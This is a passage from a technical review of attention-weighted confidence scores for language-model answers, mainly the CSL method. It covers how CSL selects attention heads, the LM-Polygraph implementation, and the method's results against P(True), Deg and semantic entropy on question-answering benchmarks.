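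Researchers still use these scores and are looking for weights that work better or take less computation. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces what models know back to their training data, uses MARS in place of length-normalized scoring. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), CoT-UQ has the language model pick out the keywords itself. Hoche and colleagues take weights from the encoder they trained to compare answers. The encoder represents each token as a vector, and they use the vector's length to measure how much the token matters to the answer. The method doesn't require removing tokens, and they report that its weights improve scores based on a single answer.

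### What new weights cannot repair

A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest token log-probabilities in the answer. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, writes "The capital is Sydney" and gives every token a probability of at least 0.9. The score is then at least log 0.9, about −0.11, whatever the weights. The correct World Cup answer scored −0.27 even with well-chosen weights, so the wrong answer about the capital ranks above it.

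Weighted likelihoods therefore miss errors to which the model gives high probability, just as semantic entropy and Deg miss errors that the model repeats across samples. LARS can sometimes do better because it can learn from labels that certain kinds of answers are often wrong, whatever their probability.

Weighting also cannot correct for probability that is split between the key word and its synonyms. Suppose a model answers the question about the Scottish bothy with "A small hut". It gives the first two words 0.9 each and "hut" 0.4, with most of the remaining probability on "cabin" and "shelter". The mean log-probability is −0.38. A weight of 0.8 on "hut" lowers the score to −0.75, the same as for "France won it". The chosen word has the same probability in both answers, even though the model was choosing between names for the same thing in the first and between different countries in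 the second.

Telling these cases apart requires information about the words the model did not choose. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) groups candidate tokens by meaning, using a single answer and no outside model. It uses a fixed vector for each token, so it ignores context and can group the wrong words together. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly discounts disagreement between candidates such as "sleep" and "sleeping". Both corrections adjust a token's uncertainty contribution before any weighting by importance, so either could be combined with token weights.

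Another problem is that each token's probability is conditional on the tokens before it. Bakman and colleagues note that once a model has written "Shake", the token "-speare" is almost certain, whether or not Shakespeare is the right answer. If a wrong name has three tokens with probabilities of 0.3, 0.99 and 0.99, weighting them equally gives the name the same score as a single token with a probability of 0.66.

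When a name spans several tokens, a method can put all of the name's weight on the least certain one. Bakman and colleagues tried this with MARS on TriviaQA and got an AUROC of 0.751 for Llama2-7B and 0.777 for Mistral-7B, almost the same as the 0.751 and 0.780 they got by splitting the weight equally among the tokens. Putting all the weight on the most certain token lowered AUROC to 0.699 and 0.722, slightly below the AUROC of the mean log-probability.

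The problem is harder to avoid when an error affects a whole sentence. If a model writes "France won it, beating Italy on penalties", the word "Italy" may have a high probability because the model has already written "France". That probability is not evidence that France won. Removing "Italy" changes the meaning of the sentence, so TokenSAR may give it a high weight and raise the score of the wrong answer. A similarity model cannot detect this dependence, because its only input is the finished text.

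*Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) gives more weight to uncertain tokens that strongly influence later ones, since a mistake in one of them can spread through the rest of the code. The paper estimates this influence from the attention weights of the model that wrote the answer.

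## Taking token weights from the model's attention heads

CSL takes its token weights from the attention heads of the model that wrote the answer, whereas TokenSAR, MARS and LARS need a second model to work out how much each token matters. CSL is based on the idea that, just before a model outputs a judgement of whether an answer is correct, some of its attention heads attend mainly to the words that determine this.

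### The algorithm

Lin and colleagues compute the score in five steps:

1. Generate an answer and record the log-probability of each token.
2. Put the question and the answer into a prompt that asks whether the answer is correct.
3. Run the model on this prompt once, and ignore whether it would reply yes or no.
4. Read how much attention the last token of the prompt gives to each answer token.
5. Divide these values by their total, so that they sum to 1, and use them as weights for the log-probabilities from step 1.

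If $a_t$ is the attention on answer token $t$, its weight in the weighted likelihood defined earlier is

$$w_t = \frac{a_t}{\sum_{s=1}^{T} a_s}$$

The second run supplies only the weights. The log-probabilities still come from the original generation, when the model did not yet have the complete answer as input.

Lin and colleagues call the text in step 2 an attention-eliciting prompt. It tells the model to focus on the answer and reply Y or N, and it includes four worked examples. Two get an N, with the reason in parentheses. In one of these, the answer places Luxor airport in the United States, although it is in Egypt according to the context. In the other, the question is about Harry's age, but the answer is that he practices witchcraft. The other two examples get a Y, including an answer about Manchester City with faulty grammar. The new question and answer follow, along with the passage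 and the earlier turns for CoQA.

The prompt ends with "Decision:", so the next token should be Y or N. The attention weights at the final token determine which earlier positions the model uses to predict that reply. The examples probably matter, because Lin and colleagues' published code uses the version of Mistral-7B without instruction training, which may not reply in the right format without them.

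Suppose one head gives "Argentina", "emerged" and "victorious" attention of 0.12, 0.01 and 0.02, and the remaining 0.85 goes to the rest of the prompt. Dividing by the total of 0.15 gives weights of 0.80, 0.07 and 0.13. The score for the correct World Cup answer is then −0.22, compared with a mean log-probability of −0.65. The head puts only 15% of its attention on the answer, but the division removes this from the score.

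The extra run takes much less time than sampling more answers because the model processes the whole prompt at once instead of generating new text token by token. It still has to process the question and the four examples, and for CoQA the passage as well, so the time depends more on the length of the prompt than on the length of the answer.

### P(True) uses the verdict

An alternative is to ask the model whether an answer is true and use its reply as the basis for the score. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) does this with P(True). The prompt contains the question, a proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False", and the score is the probability that the model assigns to option A.

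The tests covered models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction, mathematical problems and code. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding more examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, more for short answers than for code or long solutions.

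P(True) generally improved with model size. Kadavath and colleagues also found that models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a smaller model had written them. This may be because a model's own mistakes are close to the limit of what it can recognize as wrong.

CSL and P(True) can fail on different answers. As shown earlier, no choice of weights can lower the score of the wrong answer "The capital is Sydney" below −0.11. If the model rereads the answer and gives "False" a probability of 0.95, P(True) is 0.05, which correctly signals a mistake. CSL does not use this probability. It works better than P(True) when the model judges answers poorly but its attention still identifies the words that matter.

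In the tests by Lin and colleagues, P(True) had an AUROC between 0.52 and 0.82, lower than CSL's in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The models tested had 7 or 13 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger models.

The comparison with P(True) also changes both the scoring method and the prompt, because Lin and colleagues used the earlier True/False prompt for P(True), not the one they wrote for CSL. Part of CSL's advantage over P(True) could therefore come from the prompt. The run that supplies CSL's weights also yields the probability of Y without extra computation, but they do not report how well that probability predicts correctness. An operator who already computes CSL could check this on labeled questions, and could also test whether combining the two scores works better than using either alone.

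### CSL-Next: attention without the extra prompt

CSL-Next skips the second run. When the model finishes its answer, it has already computed attention weights for predicting the next token. CSL-Next takes those weights on the answer tokens, normalizes them and uses them in the same weighted sum.

This slightly reduces the computation CSL-Next needs and removes the need to design a prompt. However, the model is not prompted at that point to judge whether the answer is right. In the experiments, the next text would be a line break or another question, and it is not obvious why heads that help to predict a line break would attend more to the key words of the answer.

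Lin and colleagues recommend CSL over CSL-Next because they expect its useful heads to be more stable. CSL's attention-eliciting prompt has a fixed structure, while the generation prompt that CSL-Next relies on varies from task to task.

### The Armstrong test

Lin and colleagues tested whether attention moves to different words when the question changes. They put the same answer, about Armstrong and Aldrin landing on the Moon on July 20, 1969, into the prompt with a "when", a "who" and a "what" question in turn. Then they compared the attention on the matching words across all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B.

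They took the weight on the date, "On July 20, 1969", under the "when" question and subtracted its average weight under the "who" and "what" questions. If a head gives the date 0.40 for "when", 0.15 for "who" and 0.17 for "what", the change is 0.40 − 0.16 = 0.24. They did the same for the words that answer "who" and "what".

In all three cases, the average change was positive, with a p-value of at most $9 \times 10^{-90}$. Because the answer stayed the same, the shift must come from the question rather than from the position of the words or how common they are.

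The tiny p-value is weaker evidence than it appears because it comes from one example. If the test counted each head as a separate observation, an average shift of about 0.7 standard deviations would be enough to produce it. But heads in the same model are not independent, and they all process the same answer. The result shows that attention follows the question for this answer in this model, but not how often it does so in general.

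The test answer was also correct. To be useful as a confidence score, CSL has to put weight on the wrong word in incorrect answers across thousands of questions. Testing that requires answers labeled right or wrong. Lin and colleagues use such answers to choose the heads.

### Choosing the heads

Most heads are poor candidates, because many seem to serve grammar rather than content. Lin and colleagues therefore choose among them by how well each one predicts correctness:

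1. Set aside 1,000 questions at random as a validation set and label the model's answers right or wrong.
2. For each head $h$, compute the weighted likelihood $C^h$ of every validation answer, with weights from that head alone.
3. Compute the AUROC of $C^h$ on these answers.
4. Keep the ten heads with the highest AUROC and average their weights.
5. Use this average for all other questions.

The two World Cup answers illustrate the second and third steps. Suppose head 1 gives the three tokens of each answer weights of 0.80, 0.07 and 0.13, and head 2 gives them weights of 0.20, 0.20 and 0.60.

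| Weights | "Argentina emerged victorious" (correct) | "France won it" (wrong) | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | −0.65 | −0.38 | Wrong |
| Head 1 | −0.22 | −0.75 | Right |
| Head 2 | −0.48 | −0.27 | Wrong |
| Average of both heads | −0.35 | −0.51 | Right |

With only these two answers, head 1 would have an AUROC of 1 and head 2 an AUROC of 0. A real validation set contains many more pairs of one right and one wrong answer. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, about 530 of 1,000 answers are right and 470 wrong, which makes about 249,000 pairs.

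The last row is exactly halfway between the two heads' scores because the score is a weighted sum, so averaging the heads' normalized weights always gives the same result as averaging their scores. CSL averages the weights of ten heads, so it can be seen as an average of ten confidence scores, which is less sensitive to the peculiarities of any one head.

The procedure selects heads whose weights help separate right from wrong answers, without checking whether those weights fall on words a person would consider important. For example, a head that always favored the first token could do well on a dataset where most answers begin with the key name. A useful control would be to test a fixed rule of this kind, based only on token position, on the same validation set.

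Lin and colleagues report that the selected weights usually emphasize the relevant words but are sometimes hard to explain. One difficulty is that in the upper layers of a transformer, a token's representation also contains information from the tokens before it, so attention to "victorious" may retrieve information about "Argentina".

### Is the choice of heads a fluke?

With 1,024 candidates, a few heads could do well on the validation set by luck. This luck does not inflate the test results, because Lin and colleagues measure them on different questions. But if the choice were mostly luck, the chosen heads would lose their advantage on those questions. Lin and colleagues repeat the whole procedure with ten random splits and report the mean and standard deviation.

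For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, ranking the attention heads by AUROC gave almost the same order on the validation set as on the test set. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which equals 1 if they are identical, was above 0.97.

This correlation covers the ranking of all 1,024 heads, so if many of them are clearly bad, it can be high even when the order among the best few is uncertain. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.75 on 1,000 of these questions has a standard error of about 0.015. The heads share part of that error because they score the same answers, but the rest could still change which head ranks first.

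Uncertainty about which head ranks highest is a reason to keep several. Lin and colleagues varied the number of heads from one to all and measured the gain in AUROC over weighting all tokens equally. A single head gave a significant gain. The gain peaked at around ten heads, sometimes more, and changed little near the peak, so the exact number is not critical.

CSL did better than equal weights even when it averaged all the attention heads, which requires no labels, so the prompt by itself moves attention toward more informative tokens. CSL-Next did significantly worse than equal weights when it averaged all the heads, so its advantage depends entirely on head selection.

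Lin and colleagues compared the weights from CSL's ten selected heads with those from CSL-Next's ten selected heads for answers of more than two tokens. The correlation was almost always positive and usually near 1. They see this as preliminary evidence that the weights are meaningful, because two very different prompts led to similar weights.

The evidence is weaker than it looks because the two selections are not independent. Both use the same token log-probabilities to predict the same kind of correctness labels, so a weighting that works well on a dataset for a superficial reason will tend to turn up in both. A better test is to choose the heads on one dataset and use them on another.

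### Heads chosen on another dataset

Lin and colleagues chose heads on CoQA, whose prompts contain a passage and a conversation, then used the same heads on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The table gives AUROC and, for the transferred CSL heads, the standard deviation over ten splits.

| Dataset and model | Equal weights | CSL, heads from CoQA | CSL, heads from the same dataset | CSL-Next, heads from CoQA |
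|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, LLaMA2-13B | 0.879 | 0.886 ± 0.009 | 0.897 | 0.884 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma-7B | 0.881 | 0.890 ± 0.006 | 0.897 | 0.874 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | 0.886 | 0.897 ± 0.014 | 0.908 | 0.885 |
| Natural Questions, LLaMA2-13B | 0.695 | 0.709 ± 0.017 | 0.737 | 0.701 |
| Natural Questions, Gemma-7B | 0.758 | 0.772 ± 0.011 | 0.780 | 0.750 |
| Natural Questions, Mistral-7B | 0.711 | 0.727 ± 0.033 | 0.767 | 0.723 |

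With heads chosen on CoQA, CSL is better than equal weights in all six rows, so the selection partly carries over between datasets. But the average gain is only 0.012, compared with 0.029 for heads chosen on the same dataset. About three-fifths of CSL's advantage over equal weights therefore depends on having labels for the same kind of question.

CSL-Next transfers less well. It falls below equal weights in three of the six rows: both Gemma-7B rows and one Mistral-7B row. This fits the expectation that heads selected without a fixed prompt are less stable.

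The largest loss is in the last row, where Mistral-7B gains 0.056 on Natural Questions with heads from that dataset but only 0.016 with heads from CoQA. The smaller gain has a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice its size, so the CoQA heads were probably worse than equal weights in some of the ten splits. On average, they beat TokenSAR, which needs no labels, by only 0.001.

Part of this instability may come from CoQA being too easy. Mistral-7B answers 92% of its questions correctly, so a validation set of 1,000 questions contains only about 80 wrong answers, compared with 470 for Natural Questions. With so few wrong answers, the standard error of a head's AUROC rises to about 0.025, and the choice of heads depends more on which mistakes happen to be in the sample. Lin and colleagues did not test transfer from Natural Questions to CoQA, which would help separate the effect of having few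 wrong answers from that of a different question format.

An operator who wants to reuse heads should check the number of wrong answers in the validation set, not just its total size. The experiments do not show whether heads chosen on short answers work for long ones. Lin and colleagues note that the prompt is designed for question answering and may need changes for other tasks.

### Labels and the missing control

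CSL's main comparison is uneven because CSL uses 1,000 labeled questions to choose its attention heads, while the sum and mean of log-probabilities, TokenSAR and Deg use no labels. Testing on separate questions keeps this selection from inflating CSL's results, but any method might close some of the gap if it used the same labels.

The natural control is a probe, a small model trained on the language model's internal values to predict whether an answer is right. It could be a logistic regression that learns how to combine the 1,024 head scores, or one that uses the internal representation of the answer's last token. Lin and colleagues do not include such a probe among their baselines.

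A probe can give each head a different weight, while CSL only selects which heads to keep and weights them equally. A logistic regression on the head scores would have to fit more than 1,000 coefficients to 1,000 labels, so it would need strong limits on their size to avoid fitting noise. If a well-tuned probe did no better than CSL, that would be good evidence that attention weighting uses labels efficiently. If the probe did clearly better, CSL's lead over the label-free baselines would be less impressive.

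Other studies suggest that a trained scorer might outperform CSL when its training questions resemble the test questions. For example, LARS outperformed the other methods tested on TriviaQA with only 1,000 labeled questions. However, that comparison did not include CSL, and LARS used up to six labeled answers per question, while CSL uses one.

Vazhentsev and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to compare several trained methods with RAUQ, their attention-based score that needs no labels. They trained each method first on the dataset it would be tested on, then on all the other datasets instead. The table shows the average PRR over ten datasets of questions, summaries and translations, computed over the first half of the rejections.

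| Method | Trained on the target dataset | Trained on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Sheeps, which uses internal representations | 0.511 | 0.221 |
| Lookback Lens, which uses attention weights | 0.495 | 0.166 |
| MIND, which uses internal representations | 0.441 | 0.179 |
| SAPLMA, which uses internal representations | 0.316 | 0.027 |
| RAUQ, no training | 0.432 | 0.432 |

Of these methods, Lookback Lens is the closest to the missing control. For each head, it computes how attention divides between the prompt and the answer written so far, then trains a linear classifier on these ratios. On TriviaQA, its PRR was 0.497 when it was trained on that dataset and 0.178 when it was not. A probe in the CSL experiments might likewise score high on questions like those in its training data and much lower on new ones.

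P(IK), a classifier that Kadavath and colleagues trained alongside their work on P(True), shows a similar drop. It estimates from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. Training it adjusts the whole model, so it is much larger than a probe. After training on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.864 on other trivia questions but 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training data raised the LAMBADA score to 0.853. There was no such drop on arithmetic, where the classifier trained only on trivia had an AUROC of 0.928.

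CSL is partly protected against such a drop because, even with badly chosen heads, its score is still a weighted average of token log-probabilities, which usually predict correctness to some extent. A probe on internal representations lacks this protection if the patterns it learned do not apply to the new questions. This protection may be why the transferred heads still gave a small average gain, but only a direct comparison could confirm it.

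Trained methods can also use much more of the attention data than CSL does. *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* (2025) describes a small transformer that receives, for each token, the attention that every head in every layer gives to several preceding tokens. The paper argues that attention carries key information about uncertainty, while internal representations contain a lot of domain-specific information, which increases the risk of overfitting. The method keeps the individual attention weights because the summary ratios in Lookback Lens lose valuable information.

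Other methods avoid the problem by choosing heads without labels. For example, *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) keeps the heads with the most concentrated attention, as measured by entropy. A later section covers RAUQ's rule for choosing heads.

How much the objection matters to an operator depends on whether they already have labeled answers. Anyone who sets a threshold for a target accuracy needs labeled answers anyway and can use some of them to choose heads. The question is then whether CSL makes the best use of those labels. An operator without labels can use only the version of CSL that averages all heads, or heads chosen on another dataset.

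### LM-Polygraph's version has no head selection

The version of CSL that researchers test can depend on the software they use. LM-Polygraph, the shared software behind the benchmark described earlier, includes CSL but leaves out the step that chooses attention heads.

LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.attention_eliciting_prompt* uses the same instructions and four worked examples as the original. It adds the input and the answer, runs the model and collects the attention from the last prompt token to each answer token, for every head in every layer. LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.csl* then averages the attention over all these heads, divides by the total and computes the weighted sum. It returns the negative of the sum, so higher values mean more uncertainty. Neither module uses a validation set or picks the ten best heads.

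The code also averages the attention before normalizing it, which gives more influence to heads that put more total attention on the answer. Suppose head 2 from the earlier table gives the three answer tokens raw attention of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06, a total of 0.10, while head 1 gives them a total of 0.15. Averaging first and then normalizing yields weights of 0.56, 0.12 and 0.32 and a score of −0.32, compared with −0.35 when each head is normalized first. The difference is small here, but it could be larger across 1,024 heads if some put almost no attention on the answer.

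The code differs from a simple reading of the algorithm in two ways. It inserts the original answer tokens into the prompt instead of converting the answer to text and tokenizing it again, which ensures that each weight matches the right log-probability. It also requests the complete attention tables, although it needs only one row from each. For a 500-token prompt, the tables from Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads contain 256 million numbers, or about 1 GB at the code's 32-bit precision.

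A result for "CSL" from this software therefore describes the version without labels. According to the experiments with different numbers of heads, that version should beat equal weights but do worse than CSL with ten selected heads. A poor benchmark result for it is not evidence against the full method. Comparing it with other label-free scores is fairer than the original comparison, because none of the methods has used labeled answers.

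## What the question-answering experiments found

Lin and colleagues presented their tests of CSL at a conference in November 2024. The three models they used, LLaMA2-13B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, came out in 2023 and early 2024, so the results come from models far weaker than the leading ones of late 2026.

### How the tests worked

Each model gave one greedy answer to every question in CoQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The prompt contained one worked example for TriviaQA and five for Natural Questions. Software from earlier work treated a period as the end of an answer, so abbreviations such as "Dr." often cut answers short. Lin and colleagues changed the prompt so that answers end with a line break, which keeps the name that follows the abbreviation.

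Setting aside CSL's 1,000 validation questions left 6,983 test questions for CoQA, 8,960 for TriviaQA and 2,610 for Natural Questions. All results are averages over the ten random splits. Two other language models supplied the correctness labels, which the next section examines.

The other scores compared were the sum of the token log-probabilities, their mean, TokenSAR, P(True) and Deg. For Deg, each model sampled five extra answers per question at a temperature of 0.5.

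### AUROC

| Dataset and model | Sum | Mean | TokenSAR | P(True) | Deg | CSL | CSL-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, LLaMA2-13B | 0.882 | 0.879 | 0.879 | 0.648 | 0.817 | 0.897 | 0.896 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma-7B | 0.887 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.818 | 0.840 | 0.897 | 0.894 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | 0.888 | 0.886 | 0.887 | 0.688 | 0.819 | 0.908 | 0.907 |
| CoQA, LLaMA2-13B | 0.695 | 0.726 | 0.728 | 0.536 | 0.699 | 0.733 | 0.734 |
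| CoQA, Gemma-7B | 0.708 | 0.720 | 0.724 | 0.560 | 0.700 | 0.733 | 0.736 |
| CoQA, Mistral-7B | 0.690 | 0.706 | 0.709 | 0.523 | 0.698 | 0.718 | 0.719 |
| Natural Questions, LLaMA2-13B | 0.666 | 0.695 | 0.704 | 0.525 | 0.716 | 0.737 | 0.735 |
| Natural Questions, Gemma-7B | 0.721 | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.637 | 0.733 | 0.780 | 0.772 |
| Natural Questions, Mistral-7B | 0.692 | 0.711 | 0.726 | 0.548 | 0.730 | 0.767 | 0.757 |

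CSL has a higher AUROC than the other five methods in every row. It beats the best of them by 0.010 to 0.020 on TriviaQA, 0.006 to 0.009 on CoQA and 0.021 to 0.036 on Natural Questions. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, CSL scores the right answer above the wrong one in about 77 of every 100 pairs, compared with 71 for the mean.

The best alternative to CSL is the sum on TriviaQA, TokenSAR on CoQA, and either Deg or TokenSAR on Natural Questions. An operator who uses CSL does not have to choose among these methods, but selecting CSL's attention heads requires labeled answers, which could also be used to find the best alternative.

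Aichberger and colleagues found that dividing by length made the likelihood of a greedy answer less useful in all 18 of their combinations. The results here conflict with theirs. The sum is slightly better than the mean on TriviaQA, but the mean is better on CoQA and Natural Questions, by 0.011 to 0.037. The two studies used different models, prompts and graders. Another possible reason for the conflict is that answer length varies more with the type of question than with the chance of an error. The answers in the Natural Questions prompt, for example, range from "bed" to "the mystique regarding frontier life".

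TokenSAR does not reliably improve on unweighted scores. It beats the better of the sum and the mean by at most about 0.015 on CoQA and Natural Questions, and scores slightly below it on TriviaQA with all three models.

### Why the gains differ between datasets

Weighting all tokens equally gives an average AUROC of about 0.72 on both CoQA and Natural Questions, so the two datasets have about the same room for improvement. Using CSL's weights instead raises the average by 0.040 on Natural Questions but only 0.011 on CoQA.

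The choice of heads may explain part of this difference, because CoQA's validation sets contain so few wrong answers. The variation between splits fits this explanation. On CoQA, CSL's AUROC varies almost twice as much as the mean's for LLaMA2-13B and Mistral-7B, but on Natural Questions it varies no more than the mean's. One could test this directly by choosing the heads for Natural Questions from only about 170 questions, which would contain about as many wrong answers as a CoQA validation set, and seeing how much of the gain remains.

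Another possible explanation is that models make different kinds of errors on closed-book questions and on CoQA. A wrong answer to a closed-book question is often a wrong name or date, expressed in a few tokens. In CoQA, the model can also misread the passage or the conversation and still copy its answer from the text with high probability, in which case no choice of weights would reveal the error.

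### AUARC and the share of the possible gain

The last two columns show the reported AUARC values converted to the prediction rejection ratio (PRR), because the random and perfect values of AUARC differ between datasets.

| Dataset and model | Random | Mean | CSL | Perfect | PRR, mean | PRR, CSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, LLaMA2-13B | 0.826 | 0.960 | 0.963 | 0.984 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
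| TriviaQA, Gemma-7B | 0.781 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.974 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| TriviaQA, Mistral-7B | 0.799 | 0.952 | 0.957 | 0.978 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| CoQA, LLaMA2-13B | 0.914 | 0.961 | 0.963 | 0.996 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| CoQA, Gemma-7B | 0.926 | 0.966 | 0.969 | 0.997 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| CoQA, Mistral-7B | 0.920 | 0.961 | 0.964 | 0.997 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Natural Questions, LLaMA2-13B | 0.565 | 0.710 | 0.735 | 0.887 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
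| Natural Questions, Gemma-7B | 0.472 | 0.664 | 0.678 | 0.826 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Natural Questions, Mistral-7B | 0.529 | 0.693 | 0.723 | 0.866 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The AUARC is about 0.96 on both TriviaQA and CoQA, but most of the CoQA figure comes from the models' accuracy. The mean achieves about 85% of the possible gain on TriviaQA but only 54% to 57% on CoQA.

With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, CSL raises the share from 49% to 57%. Averaged over all rejection rates, that is about one fewer wrong answer for every 34 answers the system keeps. With LLaMA2-13B on CoQA, the share rises from 57% to 59%, or one fewer wrong answer for about every 590 kept. An operator with a task like CoQA might reasonably decide that this gain does not justify labeling 1,000 answers.

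### How certain the differences are

Lin and colleagues report standard deviations of at most about 0.007 for the likelihood-based AUROC values. These measure how much the results vary with the choice of split, but they understate how much the results would vary with new questions, because the test sets overlap heavily. Two random test sets share about 90% of their questions for TriviaQA, 87% for CoQA and 72% for Natural Questions.

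The size of the understatement is easy to work out for a simple average such as base accuracy. If a dataset has $N$ questions and each split leaves out 1,000 of them, then

$$\frac{\text{standard deviation between splits}}{\text{standard error for new questions}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{1000}{N}}$$

This ratio is 0.32 for TriviaQA, 0.35 for CoQA and 0.53 for Natural Questions, so the real uncertainty is two to three times the reported spread. The reported spread should understate the uncertainty in AUROC by a similar factor. CSL's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.003 on TriviaQA and 0.01 on the other two datasets, by the approximation used earlier for validation sets.

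The difference between two scores is more certain than either score alone, because both rank the same answers and share much of the error. CSL's lead of 0.040 over TokenSAR with Mistral-7B on Natural Questions is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. The leads of 0.006 to 0.009 on CoQA are less certain. CSL is ahead with all three models, but the models answered the same questions, so the three results are not independent. A bootstrap, which recomputes the difference on many random resamples of the test questions, would give a better estimate of the uncertainty.

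The average difference between CSL and CSL-Next is only 0.002, and CSL-Next is slightly ahead on CoQA with all three models. Lin and colleagues call the difference extremely significant, based on a test that pools the results. If that test treats overlapping splits as independent, it overstates the evidence.

### Deg improves at a higher temperature

The main comparison puts Deg at a disadvantage, because at a temperature of 0.5 the extra answers are often all the same. Suppose a model has two possible answers, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. At a temperature of 1.0, all five samples match the likelier answer 33% of the time. At 0.5, the likelier answer's probability rises to 0.94, and all five match it 74% of the time. So at 0.5, Deg often gives this answer the same score as an answer with a probability close to 1.

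Lin and colleagues repeated the comparison at a temperature of 1.0. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the three models.

| Dataset | Deg, 5 samples, temperature 0.5 | Deg, 3 samples, temperature 1.0 | Deg, 5 samples, temperature 1.0 | CSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.825 | 0.868 | 0.891 | 0.901 |
| CoQA | 0.699 | 0.725 | 0.755 | 0.728 |
| Natural Questions | 0.727 | 0.740 | 0.759 | 0.761 |

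With five samples at the higher temperature, Deg beats CSL on CoQA with every model. For LLaMA2-13B, the AUROC is 0.757 for Deg and 0.735 for CSL. Deg is also marginally ahead on Natural Questions with that model. Increasing the number of samples from three to five improves Deg by 0.019 to 0.030 on average, so more samples might have widened its lead on CoQA and closed the gap where it trails CSL.

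The AUARC results are different. With the same five samples, CSL has a higher AUARC than Deg in eight of the nine combinations, including all three on CoQA, although the differences on CoQA are tiny (0.963 against 0.961 for LLaMA2-13B). Both results can hold because AUARC gives the most weight to the top of the ranking. Deg probably ranks the most confident answers less well, since it gives nearly the same score to all answers on which the samples agree. If so, it must separate right from wrong answers better lower in the ranking.

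Which confidence score to use on CoQA therefore depends on how many answers the operator can reject. About 92% of the answers are right, so the accuracy of the remaining answers after rejecting 5% or 10% would be a more useful comparison than either area under the curve.

### CSL inside semantic entropy

Lin and colleagues replaced the answer probabilities in semantic entropy's group totals with CSL scores to reduce the effect of unimportant words. They left the rest of the method unchanged.

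The table compares CSL, which uses a single answer, with three versions of semantic entropy, which use answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. The figures are again AUROC averages over the three models.

| Dataset | Semantic entropy with the sum | Semantic entropy with the mean | Semantic entropy with CSL | CSL alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.897 | 0.902 | 0.908 | 0.901 |
| CoQA | 0.723 | 0.747 | 0.751 | 0.728 |
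| Natural Questions | 0.717 | 0.759 | 0.782 | 0.761 |

CSL improves semantic entropy in all nine combinations at this temperature. The gain is again largest with Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, where AUROC rises from 0.757 with the mean to 0.787 with CSL. On CoQA the gain is 0.005 or less for every model.

With five samples at a temperature of 1.0, the pattern is similar but the gains are smaller on Natural Questions. Gemma-7B has no gain on CoQA, where its AUROC is 0.772 with the mean and 0.771 with CSL. Grouping by meaning already removes much of the effect of wording, which may be why better token weights add so little on this dataset.

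The last column of the table shows that ordinary semantic entropy with mean log-probabilities has a higher AUROC than CSL alone in six of the nine combinations. The same is true at the higher temperature. Lin and colleagues report semantic entropy separately, as an uncertainty measure, but in these tests it is used like CSL, to predict whether the answer is right. CSL's lead throughout the main table therefore holds only among confidence scores at a temperature of 0.5. CSL comes close to the best sampling methods on TriviaQA and Natural Questions without generating extra answers, but falls behind them on CoQA.

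### One extra run against repeated sampling

Lin and colleagues estimate that CSL's extra run needs only a fraction of the computation that repeated sampling does, but they report no measured times. Vazhentsev and colleagues timed several sampling methods with Llama 3.1 8B on a single Nvidia H100 processor, averaging over all their test questions, summaries and translations.

| Method | Seconds per output, including generation | Extra time |
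|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 1.16 | none |
| Agreement by word overlap | 6.11 | 425% |
| DegMat, the question-level counterpart of Deg | 6.40 | 450% |
| Semantic entropy | 6.40 | 450% |
| SAR | 10.71 | 820% |

The word-overlap score uses no entailment model, yet it takes almost as long to compute as semantic entropy. Generating the extra answers therefore causes nearly all of the delay, and a faster entailment model would save little time. Generating the answers in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

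The measurements do not include CSL, and its advantage over sampling depends on the length of the texts. The instructions and four worked examples in its prompt take up roughly 250 tokens, while five short answers to a TriviaQA question may total fewer than 50. On such questions, CSL could require more arithmetic than sampling, but it should still be faster because it generates no new text.

A program can also reduce the computation CSL needs by storing the model's results for the instructions and examples, which are the same for every question. The model then processes only the new question and answer, plus the passage in CoQA. When answers are long, CSL is clearly faster than methods that sample extra answers, because each extra sample takes as long to generate as the original answer.

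Semantic entropy with CSL requires sampling several answers and computing weights for each one. It raises AUROC by 0.017 on average over CSL alone. Whether this gain justifies generating several times as much text depends on how serious an error would be. A service that answers in real time might use CSL alone, while someone checking a database overnight could take the time to use both.

### A later test with multiple-choice questions

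*MCQA-Eval* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested CSL again on LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B, Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-32B. It is not an independent replication, because Zhen Lin and Shubhendu Trivedi worked on both studies, but it includes newer models and uses a different kind of test.

The researchers use multiple-choice questions but show the model only the question, not the options. They then insert each option in turn as if the model had written it and compute its score. One question asks what general climate descriptions refer to, and the options include "sand" and "local weather conditions". Each question has one correct option, so the answers can be labeled correct or incorrect without a grader.

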